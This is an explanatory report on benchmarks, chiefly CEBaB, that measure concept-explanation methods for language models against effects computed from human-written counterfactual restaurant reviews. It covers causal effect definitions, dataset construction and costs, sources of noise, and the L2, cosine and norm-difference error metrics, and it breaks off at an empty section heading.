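# Benchmarks with human-written counterfactuals for testing concept explanations of language models

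## The question, and how explanations were tested before 2022

A concept explanation of a language model is an estimate of how much a human-understandable property of a text, such as praise for the food in a restaurant review, affects the model's output. Researchers have built many methods for producing these estimates, but checking them is harder because the true effect is unknown. One way to check them is to have people rewrite a text so that only one property changes, run the model on both versions, and compare the difference in output with each method's estimate.

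*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), the first large benchmark to test concept explanations using real reviews and human-written counterfactuals, gives the example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a model reads this review and predicts a rating from one to five stars. How much does the mention of the rude waiter lower the prediction?

Service is a concept, meaning a property of a text that can take several values. In this case they are positive, negative, and unknown if the reviewer left it out. The line is positive on food and ambiance, negative on service and unknown on noise. The star-rating model is the explained model, and an explanation method is any procedure that estimates how the model's output would change if a concept changed. If the concept change is from negative to positive service, the counterfactual is the review that the same diner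 would have written after the same evening with a friendly waiter. Nobody has that review, so every test has to use another text in its place, called an approximate counterfactual. If a person writes this text by editing the original to change only one concept, it is a human-written counterfactual, such as "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter."

In the toy example, readers rated the original four stars and the edited line five. The explanation has to account for the change in the model's prediction, which may be larger or smaller than one star.

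### Why comparing existing reviews misleads

The cheap way to answer the question is to gather reviews that praise the service and reviews that complain about it, and to subtract the model's average rating for the complaints from its average for the praise. This goes wrong when good service and good food tend to occur together. Here are 200 invented reviews, with the average rating that an imaginary model gives to each kind:

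| | Good service | Bad service |
|---|---|---|
| Good food | 80 reviews, 4.5 stars | 20 reviews, 4.0 stars |
| Bad food | 20 reviews, 2.5 stars | 80 reviews, 2.0 stars |
| All | 100 reviews, 4.1 stars | 100 reviews, 2.4 stars |

In each of the first two rows, good service raises this model's output by half a star. The apparent effect in the bottom row is 1.7 stars, more than three times as much, because most diners who had good service also had good food, and good food raises the output by two stars.

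A confounder is a factor that influences both the concept under study and the outcome, so the two can correlate even if the concept has no effect on the outcome. In the table, the confounder might be the restaurant's manager, since a good manager hires both good waiters and good cooks, and good cooking raises the rating. Comparing reviews within a row removes the error, but only because the invented example has just one other concept and somebody has labelled it.

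A mediator is a concept through which another concept exerts part of its effect. If a noisy room spoils the ambiance, and complaints about ambiance lower the rating, then ambiance mediates the effect of noise. Holding food fixed while studying service prevents a mistake, but holding ambiance fixed while studying noise removes the part of its effect that passes through ambiance. This is appropriate only when measuring the direct effect alone.

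### The two effects

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, applied this distinction to image classifiers. They imagine a training set of photographs in which the presence of cars and bicycles has a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that has nonetheless learned to recognise bicycles without using the cars. Editing the cars out of the photographs hardly changes the score for "bicycle", but a method that relies on correlation will still identify cars as the reason for the prediction.

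Editing out the cars is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl denotes with the do-operator. Conditioning on a concept having the value $c$ selects the texts that happen to have it, along with whatever usually accompanies it, whereas $do(C=c)$ sets the concept to $c$ and leaves alone everything that the concept does not influence.

Let $f(x)$ be the explained model's output for a text $x$, a vector with one probability for each star rating. Let $u$ stand for the circumstances behind a review (this diner, this evening), and $G$ for the data-generating process, the causal process by which concepts and chance produce the texts. The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, of moving concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ is then

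$$\mathrm{ICaCE}(x_u^{C=c}, c') = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=c',\, U=u)\big] - f(x_u^{C=c}).$$

The last term is the output for the review that exists. The term before it is an average over the reviews that the same diner might have written after the same evening with the concept set to $c'$; it has to be an average because one evening can lead to many wordings. In practice a researcher has one rewritten text, and the measured effect is a plain subtraction:

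$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}} = f(x_u^{C=c'}) - f(x_u^{C=c}).$$

Suppose the model gives the lobster review the probabilities (0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.15) for one to five stars, and gives the version with the friendly waiter (0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.35, 0.50). The effect of making the waiter friendly is the difference, (−0.03, −0.07, −0.15, −0.10, +0.35). The expected rating rises from 3.55 to 4.28 stars, so in this invented example the rude waiter lowers the expected rating by about 0.7 stars.

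The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the corresponding average over the whole population of texts:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, c, c') = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=c')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=c)\big].$$

One estimates the CaCE by averaging the measured individual effects over all pairs of texts with that concept change. In the invented table, the CaCE of good service is 0.5 stars. Replacing the do-operator in the formula with ordinary conditioning gives the misleading 1.7. The average can also hide large individual effects, because effects in opposite directions cancel. Abraham and colleagues had a different reason for building their main score on the individual effect. They think the practical question is why a model gave this output for this actual input.

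Both formulas refer to something unobserved, as is usual in causal inference. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, use the example of a forum where each post carries a male or a female icon. Nobody can see how many likes the same post would have received with the other icon. To estimate the icon's effect from the forum's records alone, an analyst must assume that the records include every confounder and that every sort of post has some chance of appearing with either icon. A trained model is much easier to study, because anyone with access to it can run it on any text as often as they like. Only the counterfactual text is missing, and once it exists, the outcome takes a moment to compute.

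### Testing without counterfactual texts

Before 2022 that text was mostly unavailable, and researchers judged explanation methods in other ways, such as testing whether an explanation helps a person predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first such tests that isolated the explanation's effect. They collected 2,166 predictions from trained undergraduates about two classifiers, one for movie-review sentences and one that predicts income from census records. In the test closest to this report's question, a student saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered input, and guessed the model's prediction for the altered input. The student then repeated the task while seeing explanations of the original predictions.

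Few of the five methods helped. On text, across both test designs, students guessed right about 63% of the time without explanations, and no method raised that by more than 3.8 percentage points, with margins of error of nine points or more. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, added 11 points on the census records. Showing students a similar known case added 9.5 points when they had to predict the classifier's output on altered inputs. The students' own ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would guess correctly, which is a reason not to judge explanations by how convincing they look. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews other studies, whose results were also mixed. One found that highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures, while another found some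 word-based explanations useful.

These tests score the explanation and its reader together, which is a problem for someone who wants to know the effect of service on a rating. A correct estimate of 0.7 stars gets no credit if the reader forgets it, and some of Hase and Bansal's students reported trouble retaining what they had learned. Readers guess only "positive" or "negative", so the tests also cannot distinguish an estimate of 0.7 from one of 0.2. An algorithm wrote the altered sentences by swapping words, with results such as "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." Several things change at once in that sentence, and none of them is a concept anyone had named.

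Other researchers compared methods with each other. According to Abraham and colleagues, most earlier comparisons measured how well one method's results correlated with another's, without a known true effect to check them against. Agreement doesn't show that either method is right, because both may mistake correlation for causation.

Goyal and colleagues had already tested a clear case of this with images simple enough for the true effect to be computed. Each image contained one red or green bar, and a network learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The researchers chose how strongly colour was correlated with orientation. Because they drew the images themselves, they could redraw any bar in the other colour without changing its position or width, and record the change in the network's output. They compared the true CaCE, calculated from these changes, with the results of two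 methods. ConExp subtracts the average output for images without the concept from the average for images with it, as in the bottom row of the restaurant table. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the concept and tests whether moving in that direction raises the network's score for a class.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | ConExp | TCAV |
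|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the network ignores colour, but both methods show an effect. A high TCAV score for a concept that has no effect is an error, even though the score is not a change in probability and its distance from the true value therefore means little. The same pattern held for coloured handwritten digits and for room photographs with an object pasted in.

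These experiments showed that correlational methods can fail badly, but they could not show how well any method works on language. A bar's colour was one setting in a drawing program, so it could be changed without affecting anything else. Even some images could not be handled this way. For photographs of celebrities' faces there was no program to rerun, so the researchers had to use another generative model's edits of hair colour in place of true counterfactuals.

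Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text in *CausaLM*. Their method explains a language model by training a second copy of it to forget a concept. To test the method, they needed texts in which one concept changed and the rest stayed the same. They thought that text generators of the time could not reliably make such changes and that editing large datasets by hand was too expensive, so they used rules to make them.

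For one dataset, they took 10,000 reviews of films, books and household products and used a part-of-speech tagger to find and delete every adjective. "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table." For another, they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, each describing a person's emotional state, and made counterfactuals by swapping names and pronouns to change the person's gender, or names alone to change the apparent race. "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" became "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym." They also dropped or reweighted examples to make the correlation between concept and label weak, moderate or strong, so they could check whether a method's estimates changed with the correlation. For adjectives, the three correlations were 0.06, 0.40 and 0.76.

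This produced the first measured concept effects for text, but only for a narrow kind of concept. A rule can delete adjectives because a tagger can find them, but it can't rewrite a review so that the waiter is polite, and a complaint such as "we waited an hour for water" contains no adjective to delete. Feder and colleagues wrote that deleting adjectives measures the literal impact of the words and misses the more abstract notion that the words only partly express. They called the template sentences "still synthetic and somewhat unrealistic." They had no counterfactuals for a third concept, the topic of a review, because changing the topic would have meant rewriting the whole text. Their version of CaCE also sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so it measures the size of a change in the output but not its direction.

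### Human edits that flip the label

People can rewrite a whole text, and by 2020 two groups had paid or persuaded them to do it, for purposes other than explanation. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, wanted classifiers that rely less on accidental patterns, such as the word "horror" counting against a film. They gave crowd workers a movie review and asked them to reverse its sentiment, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. Two workers edited each of 2,500 reviews, at 65 cents per revision and about five minutes apiece. After checking, the authors had 2,440 reviews with one revision each. (They collected a similar set of sentence pairs for a logical-inference task, and the whole project cost $10,778.)

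A recurrent neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. Training on both versions largely closed the gap.

The revisions are of little use for measuring concept effects, because workers were told which label the revised review should have but chose for themselves how to change the text. Some turned "3 stars out of 10" into "8 stars out of 10." Others added sarcastic quotation marks, or swapped "captivating" for "mind numbing." Kaushik and colleagues compared the two revisions of each review and found that, of the word positions changed by either worker, only about a quarter were changed by both. In the longest reviews the share was 16%. A worker told to make the lobster review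 negative might criticize the lobster, the decor or both. The model's output would shift, and there would be no way to tell how much of the shift came from food and how much from ambiance.

An edit can also change too little. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses a simple statistical model in which several features of a text are legitimately relevant to its label. An edit only has to change the label, so a worker who favours one kind of edit may alter only one or two of those features. The paper's concern was what a classifier learns from such edits, but they also matter for measuring concepts, because a flipped label doesn't guarantee that any particular concept has flipped with it.

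In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, in most cases the people who had built the original dataset, make small changes to test examples from ten datasets. The changes usually altered the correct answer, and for most datasets each example took one to three minutes. The researchers then measured contrast consistency, which is how often a model got an original and all its variants right. On movie reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and its consistency was 77.8%. Human accuracy barely changed, so the edited reviews were no harder to read.

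Their published example from the movie reviews has the same defect for our purposes. The edit changes the premise from promising to perfect, the gags from copious to hilarious, and the film's failure to connect with its audience into a deep connection. For some datasets, Gardner and colleagues recorded which phenomenon each edit targeted, which comes closer to a concept. In a task about the order of events, for instance, they separated edits to verb tense from edits to words like "before" and "after." But they still scored the model against the correct answer, whereas an explanation method has to predict what the model will do whether or not it is right. If a model treats "rude" as praise, the explanation still has to predict how that concept affects the model's output.

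Scoring against a label also makes some informative edits useless. Kaushik and colleagues rejected revisions that didn't change the sentiment, as their purpose required. But when testing an explanation, an edit that changes one concept and leaves the rating alone is still informative, because it measures an effect of zero. Abraham and colleagues instead told workers which aspect of the meal to change, and to what value, without specifying what the star rating should be.

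## 2022: how the CEBaB reviews were written, checked and paid for

CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) started from short reviews that diners had posted on OpenTable, a restaurant-booking site. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, one of the benchmark's authors, had downloaded a large collection in 2010. Abraham and colleagues drew 2,299 reviews of 1,084 US restaurants from this collection. The sample leans towards complaints, since 1,207 of the diners had given two stars.

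With funding from Meta AI, the team then hired 254 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. It knew all of them from earlier projects. Between 31 January and 24 February 2022, the workers expanded the 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts and labelled them.

### Editing, checking and rating

In the first phase, 183 workers edited reviews so that the text conveyed a positive, negative or unknown opinion of one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise). For "unknown", the worker had to hide what the diner thought of the concept. Everything else had to stay constant. For example, a worker who made the room noisy was not supposed to make the ambiance worse as well. The edits therefore come closer to capturing a concept's direct effect than its total effect, which includes changes it causes in other concepts.

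Each original could lead to eight edits, two for each concept. The workers wrote 12,790 edits, or between five and six per original. Many edits changed most of the text. Abraham and colleagues measured the character edit distance between each original and its edit, as a share of the longer text's length, and found that the distribution peaked at about 0.28 and 0.77. Short reviews are hard to edit lightly, because removing what a review says about the food means deleting most of it if the review is mostly about food. One such edit consists only of the words "I liked the restaurant a lot" and a trailing comma.

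In the second phase, 174 workers read the texts and chose "positive", "negative" or "can't tell" for a given concept. Five workers judged each text, and a label became the majority label if at least three chose it. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editing goal.

That figure means that workers changed the concept they were told to change. The labels only partly show whether they left the other three alone. The 15,089 texts and four concepts make 60,356 combinations, and workers labelled 46,653 of them. In a sample record that Abraham and colleagues published with the data, an original review complaining about an overbooked restaurant has five labels for service and five for noise, from two separate groups of workers, and blank fields for food and ambiance.

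In 642 cases, a worker judged a text they had written themselves. Removing those judgements would have changed only 24 majority labels, so the team kept them.

In the third phase, 155 workers rated the texts from one to five stars, again with five workers per text. At least three of the five agreed on 88% of the texts. These ratings reflect how strangers read the text, which can differ from what the diner thought. For example, the diner in the overbooking record gave the restaurant two stars overall and three for the food, which the review doesn't mention, but four of the five workers gave the review one star. For texts without a majority, the original release has no single rating, while a simplified release, described in *Dataset Card for "CEBaB"*, uses the median.

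### Edit pairs

The unit of measurement in CEBaB is the edit pair: two texts from the same original that differ in the label of one concept only. One of the two may be the original, but it doesn't have to be. The lobster review with a friendly waiter and the version with no waiter at all form a pair for service, positive against unknown. Abraham and colleagues counted 9,768 pairs across the whole dataset:

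| Concept | Negative/positive | Negative/unknown | Positive/unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | 1,316 | 1,291 |
| Service | 851 | 857 | 938 |
| Ambiance | 947 | 585 | 472 |
| Noise | 1,145 | 208 | 260 |

Noise has more negative/positive pairs than food, but only 208 negative/unknown pairs, against 1,316 for food. A lack of suitable texts can't be the reason, because 5,883 texts are labeled "unknown" for noise, more than for any other concept. The shortage matters most in testing, because the test set holds only about 11% of the texts. If the pairs are spread evenly, it has about two dozen negative/unknown pairs for noise, and a few odd edits could shift the result.

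The later paper *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) reports 19,684 pairs from the training set alone, partly because it counts every pair in both directions. Half of that, 9,842, is still slightly more than the total in the table, so the paper must also define a pair more loosely.

### Keeping siblings apart

The benchmark has a training set of 11,728 texts, a development set of 1,673 for tuning and a test set of 1,689, which add up to one more than the published total. Abraham and colleagues kept each original and all its edits in the same set. If they had put the lobster review with the rude waiter in the training set and its friendly-waiter edit in the test set, the model being explained could have memorised the first review's rating. The measured effect would then partly reflect that memory instead of how the model treats service in reviews it has never seen.

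A whole group also went into the training set if the workers failed to reach a majority on at least one text in it. This left 544 of the 2,299 groups for development and testing. Because these groups contain no reviews without a majority, the test labels are probably cleaner than those of the dataset as a whole.

The training set comes in two versions. The inclusive version has all 11,728 texts, and the exclusive version has one text from each group, 1,755 in all. A model that trains on the lobster review and all its edits gets examples in which food, service, ambiance and noise change one at a time, with the resulting rating for each change. These examples separate the effects of the concepts in advance, both for the model being explained and for any explanation method that trains on them.

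Abraham and colleagues therefore trained the models they wanted to explain on the exclusive version, which made them somewhat less accurate. BERT's macro-F1 on the test set, a score from 0 to 1 that weights the five star ratings equally, was 0.70 after exclusive training and 0.73 after inclusive training. An older type of recurrent network scored 0.60 and 0.68, respectively.

The exclusive set is still not a sample of ordinary reviews, because about 85% of its texts are edits if each text in a group was equally likely to be drawn. An edit changes one concept regardless of the others, so the concepts are probably less correlated in this set than in the reviews diners wrote. A method that confuses correlation with causation may therefore do better here than it would on ordinary reviews.

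### What the workers earned

Abraham and colleagues paid $0.25 for each edit and $0.35 for each batch of ten labels, whether these were concept labels or star ratings. From these rates and the published counts one can estimate the total:

| Task | Number | Rate | Estimated pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 12,790 | $0.25 each | $3,198 |
| Concept labels | 46,653 × 5 = 233,265 | $0.35 per ten | $8,164 |
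| Star ratings | 15,089 × 5 = 75,445 | $0.35 per ten | $2,641 |
| Total | | | about $14,000 |

The estimate assumes that every batch was full, that each labeled pair of text and concept had exactly five labels, and that the team didn't pay for any work left out of the final dataset, such as pilots or rejected edits. It excludes Amazon's fees and the researchers' own time.

The cost estimate depends most on the assumption that judging one concept in one text counted as one of the ten items in a batch. If judging all four concepts in a text counted as one item, the total would fall to about $8,500. The higher figure is more likely, because different workers judged service and noise in the published record.

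On the higher figure, each edit pair cost about $1.43, and checking and rating the texts cost more than three times as much as writing them. CEBaB workers were paid little for each edit. Kaushik and colleagues had paid their film-review editors 65 cents for about five minutes' work, and had timed them to make sure that the pay exceeded the federal minimum wage. A CEBaB worker had to finish an edit in just under two minutes to earn as much per hour.

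*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of human-written counterfactuals as one reason to replace them. A research group with corporate funding can afford $14,000, but that sum covered only four concepts in short reviews of one kind of business. A new domain means paying again, at higher rates if the texts are longer.

### Effects on readers and on BERT

Abraham and colleagues used the edit pairs to measure how much a concept changes human readers' ratings and how much it changes a model's output. They report both effects in stars. For BERT, they took the most probable rating as the output and averaged over five training runs.

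| | Negative to positive: readers | BERT | Negative to unknown: readers | BERT | Positive to unknown: readers | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Food matters most to both, and noise least. For most concepts, hiding a complaint raises the rating clearly more than hiding praise lowers it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has learned the real-world effects.

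The largest gap in the first column is for service. Changing it from negative to positive raises readers' ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's predicted ratings by 1.42 stars, so an explanation of BERT has to give 1.42.

The table doesn't support the claim that BERT overreacts to bad service, because the readers' averages don't add up. For any one review, changing service from negative to unknown and then from unknown to positive has the same total effect as changing it directly from negative to positive, so averages over the same reviews should add up too. BERT's averages for the two steps sum to 1.34 (0.89 plus 0.45), close to its 1.42 for the direct change, but the readers' sum to 1.44 (0.91 plus 0.53), far from their 0.98.

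The three averages for readers must therefore come from rather different sets of reviews. They pool the training, development and test sets, and many groups lack one of the versions. The indirect figure of 1.44 is almost the same as BERT's 1.42, so much of the apparent gap may come from differences in which reviews each average includes.

### How far to trust a single edit

Abraham and colleagues write in the dataset's documentation that they know of no errors or noise but that "it is safe to assume that such things exist." Their paper gives some evidence of how much error and noise there is.

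Abraham and colleagues allowed the same worker's edits to appear in both the training and the test set, so a model might learn a worker's style and use it as a clue. To check, they trained a language model, RoBERTa, to guess which of the five most prolific workers had written a text. It was right 27% of the time, against 16% for random guessing. With fifteen workers, the figures were 11% and 7%. Macro-F1, which gives every worker equal weight, was at most barely better than chance. The model had probably mostly learned which workers wrote the most, and style is probably a minor problem.

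The wording of individual edits is a bigger source of noise. For 176 combinations of review and goal, the dataset contains two different edits. In 132 of these cases both edits have a majority rating, and in most of those the two ratings differ by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues consider this noise too small to affect the ratings much. But one star is about the average effect of changing the service from bad to good, so in some cases the choice between two acceptable wordings affects readers' ratings as much as the concept does.

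A few edits miss the concept they were meant to change. The paper prints eight randomly chosen edit pairs, and one of them is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" CEBaB treats these as differing only in ambiance, which is negative in the first and unknown in the second, but the edit changed the diner's opinion of the whole visit. Readers gave the first review one star and the second five, so the pair records a gain of four stars from removing the diner's opinion of the ambiance. The average gain for that change is 0.91 stars.

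Both sentences passed the check. Three of five workers took "hated" as a complaint about the ambiance, and three of five couldn't judge the ambiance from "loved", so each majority label matched its goal. The workers judged each text alone, and no step required anyone to compare the two. Another pair in the sample has a milder version of this problem. The original reads "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." To make the review negative about noise, the worker replaced "a HOTEL" with "an extremely loud", which also removed the remark about the hotel. The rating fell from three stars to one. Eight pairs are too few to estimate how common such cases are.

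All this limits how well any explanation method can score. The benchmark compares a method's estimate with the effect measured on one worker's edit, and the method can't know which wording that worker chose. Let $\tilde x_1$ and $\tilde x_2$ be two independent edits of the same review with the same goal, and let $D$ be the average distance between the model's outputs for them:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(\tilde x_1) - f(\tilde x_2) \rVert.$$

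Whatever output $m$ the method predicts for the counterfactual, the distance between the two edits' outputs is at most the sum of their distances from $m$:

$$\lVert f(\tilde x_1) - f(\tilde x_2) \rVert \le \lVert f(\tilde x_1) - m \rVert + \lVert f(\tilde x_2) - m \rVert.$$

Averaging both sides shows that the method's expected error is at least $D/2$. A method that used a second worker's edit as its prediction would have an expected error of $D$. The lowest achievable expected error is therefore between $D/2$ and $D$.

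In the invented lobster example, the model's probabilities for the version with the friendly waiter were (0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.35, 0.50). Suppose another worker writes "and a waiter who made our night", and the model's probabilities for that version are (0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.22, 0.70). The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.24. If both wordings are equally likely, no method can have an average error below 0.12 on this review, even if it describes the model perfectly.

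Abraham and colleagues compared readers' ratings of the double edits, not the model's outputs, so $D$ can't be calculated from their results. Anyone with the dataset and the model could compute it. In a later paper, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, the best methods came within an average distance of 0.45 of the measured effects on BERT, compared with 0.94 for random guessing. The lowest achievable error for BERT is therefore at most 0.45, but its exact value is unknown.

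Random differences in wording distort the ranking of methods less than habits the workers share, because every method faces the same edits and random differences average out over many pairs. If most workers exaggerate, and write "horrid" where the diner would have written "slow", the measured effects are too large, and a method that trains on human edits can improve its score by learning the same exaggeration. Toker and colleagues similarly object that CEBaB's reference effects are approximations of something unobserved. A worker imagines how the review would have read, whereas the structural counterfactuals in *LIBERTy* come from rerunning a known process with its random inputs held fixed.

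Averaging over several human edits would reduce the random part of the noise. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) gets more robust estimates by averaging the effects from several generated or retrieved texts, but the reference they are compared with is still a single human edit. At CEBaB's rates, writing a second edit for every one in the development and test sets would have cost about $700, or $2,700 with checking and rating.

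## How an estimated effect is scored against a measured one

A measured effect is a vector with one entry per class, and a method's estimate is a vector of the same length. Abraham and colleagues take the distance between the two vectors, average it over all pairs, and call the result the ICaCE-Error. If $P$ is the set of pairs, $y$ the measured effect and $z$ the estimate, then

$$\text{ICaCE-Error} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,\,x')\in P} \mathrm{Dist}(y, z), \qquad y = f(x') - f(x).$$

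The method has access to the original text $x$, but not to the edited text $x'$. Lower is better.

Suppose a model sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive. For a review that complains about the service, its probabilities are (0.20, 0.50, 0.30). When the review is edited to praise the service, they become (0.05, 0.15, 0.80), so the measured effect is (−0.15, −0.35, +0.50). Method A's estimate is (−0.05, −0.10, +0.15), which has nearly the right direction but less than a third of the right size. Method B's estimate is (+0.50, −0.15, −0.35), which has the measured numbers in the wrong order and would mean that better service makes a negative label much more likely.

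### Three distances

Abraham and colleagues use three versions of Dist:

$$\mathrm{L2} = \lVert y - z\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{Cosine} = 1 - \frac{y\cdot z}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{NormDiff} = \big|\,\lVert y\rVert - \lVert z\rVert\,\big|.$$

For Method A, $y - z$ is (−0.10, −0.25, +0.35). The squares add up to 0.195, and the square root of that is 0.44. The other entries follow in the same way from the lengths of the vectors, which are 0.63 for the measured effect, 0.19 for Method A and 0.63 for Method B:

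| | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.44 | 0.001 | 0.44 |
| Method B | 1.09 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

The cosine distance depends only on direction. It ranges from 0 for the same direction, through 1 for a right angle, to 2 for the opposite direction. Method A scores almost perfectly on it, and would score the same if its estimate were ten times larger. The difference of norms depends only on size, so Method B scores perfectly even though its explanation would mislead anyone who used it. Method B's estimate is also impossible, since it would lower the probability of "positive" from 0.30 to −0.05, but none of the three distances penalizes that.

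The L2 distance depends on both direction and size, and here it favours Method A. It also favours cautious estimates. If $\theta$ is the angle between the estimate and the measured effect, the estimate has a smaller L2 error than a guess of no effect only when

$$\lVert z\rVert < 2\,\lVert y\rVert\cos\theta.$$

When the estimated effect points 60 degrees away from the measured one, an estimate of the right size scores no better on L2 than an estimate of zero, and an estimate of half the right size scores best. If a method's direction is uncertain, shrinking its estimates can therefore improve its L2 score, but this worsens its difference of norms.

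Abraham and colleagues let the user choose the distance, depending on whether direction or size matters more. For LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three distances, which is 0.29 for Method A and 0.86 for Method B. The mean makes methods easy to rank, but a reader can't tell from a value of 0.5 whether a method gets the direction or the size wrong.

Published averages also differ in how they weight the pairs. The formula above counts every pair equally. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues instead take the mean over 24 concept changes, six for each of the four concepts. The scarce negative/unknown pairs for noise then have as much total weight as the far more numerous ones for food, so a few unusual noise edits can move this mean more than they would move an average over pairs.

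### What uninformative methods score

A method that always predicts no effect gives the estimate (0, 0, 0). Its L2 distance and its difference of norms both equal the length of the measured effect, which is 0.63 in the example. Method B's L2 distance is much worse, at 1.09. The cosine distance is undefined because its formula divides by zero, so an evaluator has to choose a value. The natural choice is 1, the value for an estimate that points neither toward nor away from the measured effect.

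As a random baseline, Abraham and colleagues use the difference between two random probability vectors as the estimate. For BERT with five classes, this scores 0.94 on L2, 1.00 on cosine distance and 0.67 on the difference of norms. The cosine distance is 1.00 because swapping the two random vectors reverses the estimate, so right and wrong directions balance out on average.

They don't report a baseline that always predicts no effect, but one of their results comes close to it. On the five-class recurrent network, CausaLM, the method that trains a copy of the model to forget a concept, has an L2 distance of 0.76, a cosine distance of 1.00 and a difference of norms of 0.76. The difference of norms can't exceed the L2 distance, and the two are equal only if the estimate points in exactly the same direction as the effect or if one of the vectors is zero. A cosine distance of 1.00 rules out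 the same direction, so CausaLM's estimates for this network must have been close to zero.

Random guessing on the same network scored 0.89, 1.00 and 0.62. Predicting almost no effect therefore does better than random guessing on L2 but worse on the difference of norms. A method that beats the random baseline on L2 alone may only be making small estimates, so a useful method should also beat the no-effect score and have a cosine distance clearly below 1.

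Random explanations can also test the measure itself. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) proposes checking that explanations built from random concepts score as less faithful, and reports that earlier measures for a related family of explanations fail this check. The three CEBaB distances have a similar weakness when used alone, since Method B gets a perfect score on the difference of norms.

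### Why errors from different tasks are not comparable

Abraham and colleagues trained each model on three versions of the rating task. The five-class version uses the stars as they are. The three-class version groups one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, with three stars as neutral. The two-class version drops the three-star reviews. The random baseline for BERT changes with the task:

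| Classes | L2 | Cosine | Difference of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Three | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Five | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The same explanation problem tends to have a lower L2 error when there are fewer classes, mainly because the measured effects shrink. In the five-class task, the edit that takes the lobster review from four stars to five should move a good deal of probability from one class to another. In the two-class task, both versions are positive, so a good model's output hardly changes. CausaLM's estimates for the recurrent network were near zero, and their L2 error was 0.76 with five classes, 0.53 with three and 0.28 with two. An error of 0.50 would therefore be much better than predicting no effect in the five-class task, but much worse in the two-class task.

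With two classes, whatever one class gains the other loses, so every effect has the form $(-d, +d)$. The cosine distance of an estimate of the same form then also depends only on its sign, and is 0 if the sign is right and 2 if it is wrong. The average distance is therefore twice the share of estimates with the wrong sign. An effect of 0.001 counts as much in this average as an effect of 0.5, although the sign of the smaller effect may depend on a trivial choice of words.

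Even with the number of classes fixed, the error from random guessing depends on the model being explained. In the five-class task, random guessing has an L2 error of 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.81 for GPT-2, an early text-generating model. A method with an error of 0.80 would be much better than chance on RoBERTa but about the same as chance on GPT-2. Errors are therefore only comparable between methods that explain the same model on the same task.

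### Errors on single texts and errors on averages

The ICaCE-Error compares effects one text at a time and then averages the distances. Abraham and colleagues also define a CaCE-Error, which averages the effects first and then takes a single distance:

$$\text{CaCE-Error} = \lVert \bar y - \bar z\rVert,$$

where $\bar y$ and $\bar z$ are the average measured effect and the average estimate for one concept change.

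Suppose improving the service has a measured effect of (−0.15, −0.35, +0.50) on the first review and only (−0.05, −0.05, +0.10) on another. The average is (−0.10, −0.20, +0.30). A method that returns this average for every review has a CaCE-Error of zero, but its L2 distance is 0.25 on each of the two reviews. ConExp can't capture such differences between reviews because it subtracts group averages, so its estimate doesn't depend on the text.

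With L2, the CaCE-Error can't be larger than the ICaCE-Error, because it averages the effects before comparing them, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Most of the noise from workers' wording cancels too. The CaCE-Error is therefore the better test of a claim about the model in general, such as how much it depends on service, while the ICaCE-Error tests claims about a particular review. Abraham and colleagues evaluated methods only on individual effects.

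### Order-faithfulness

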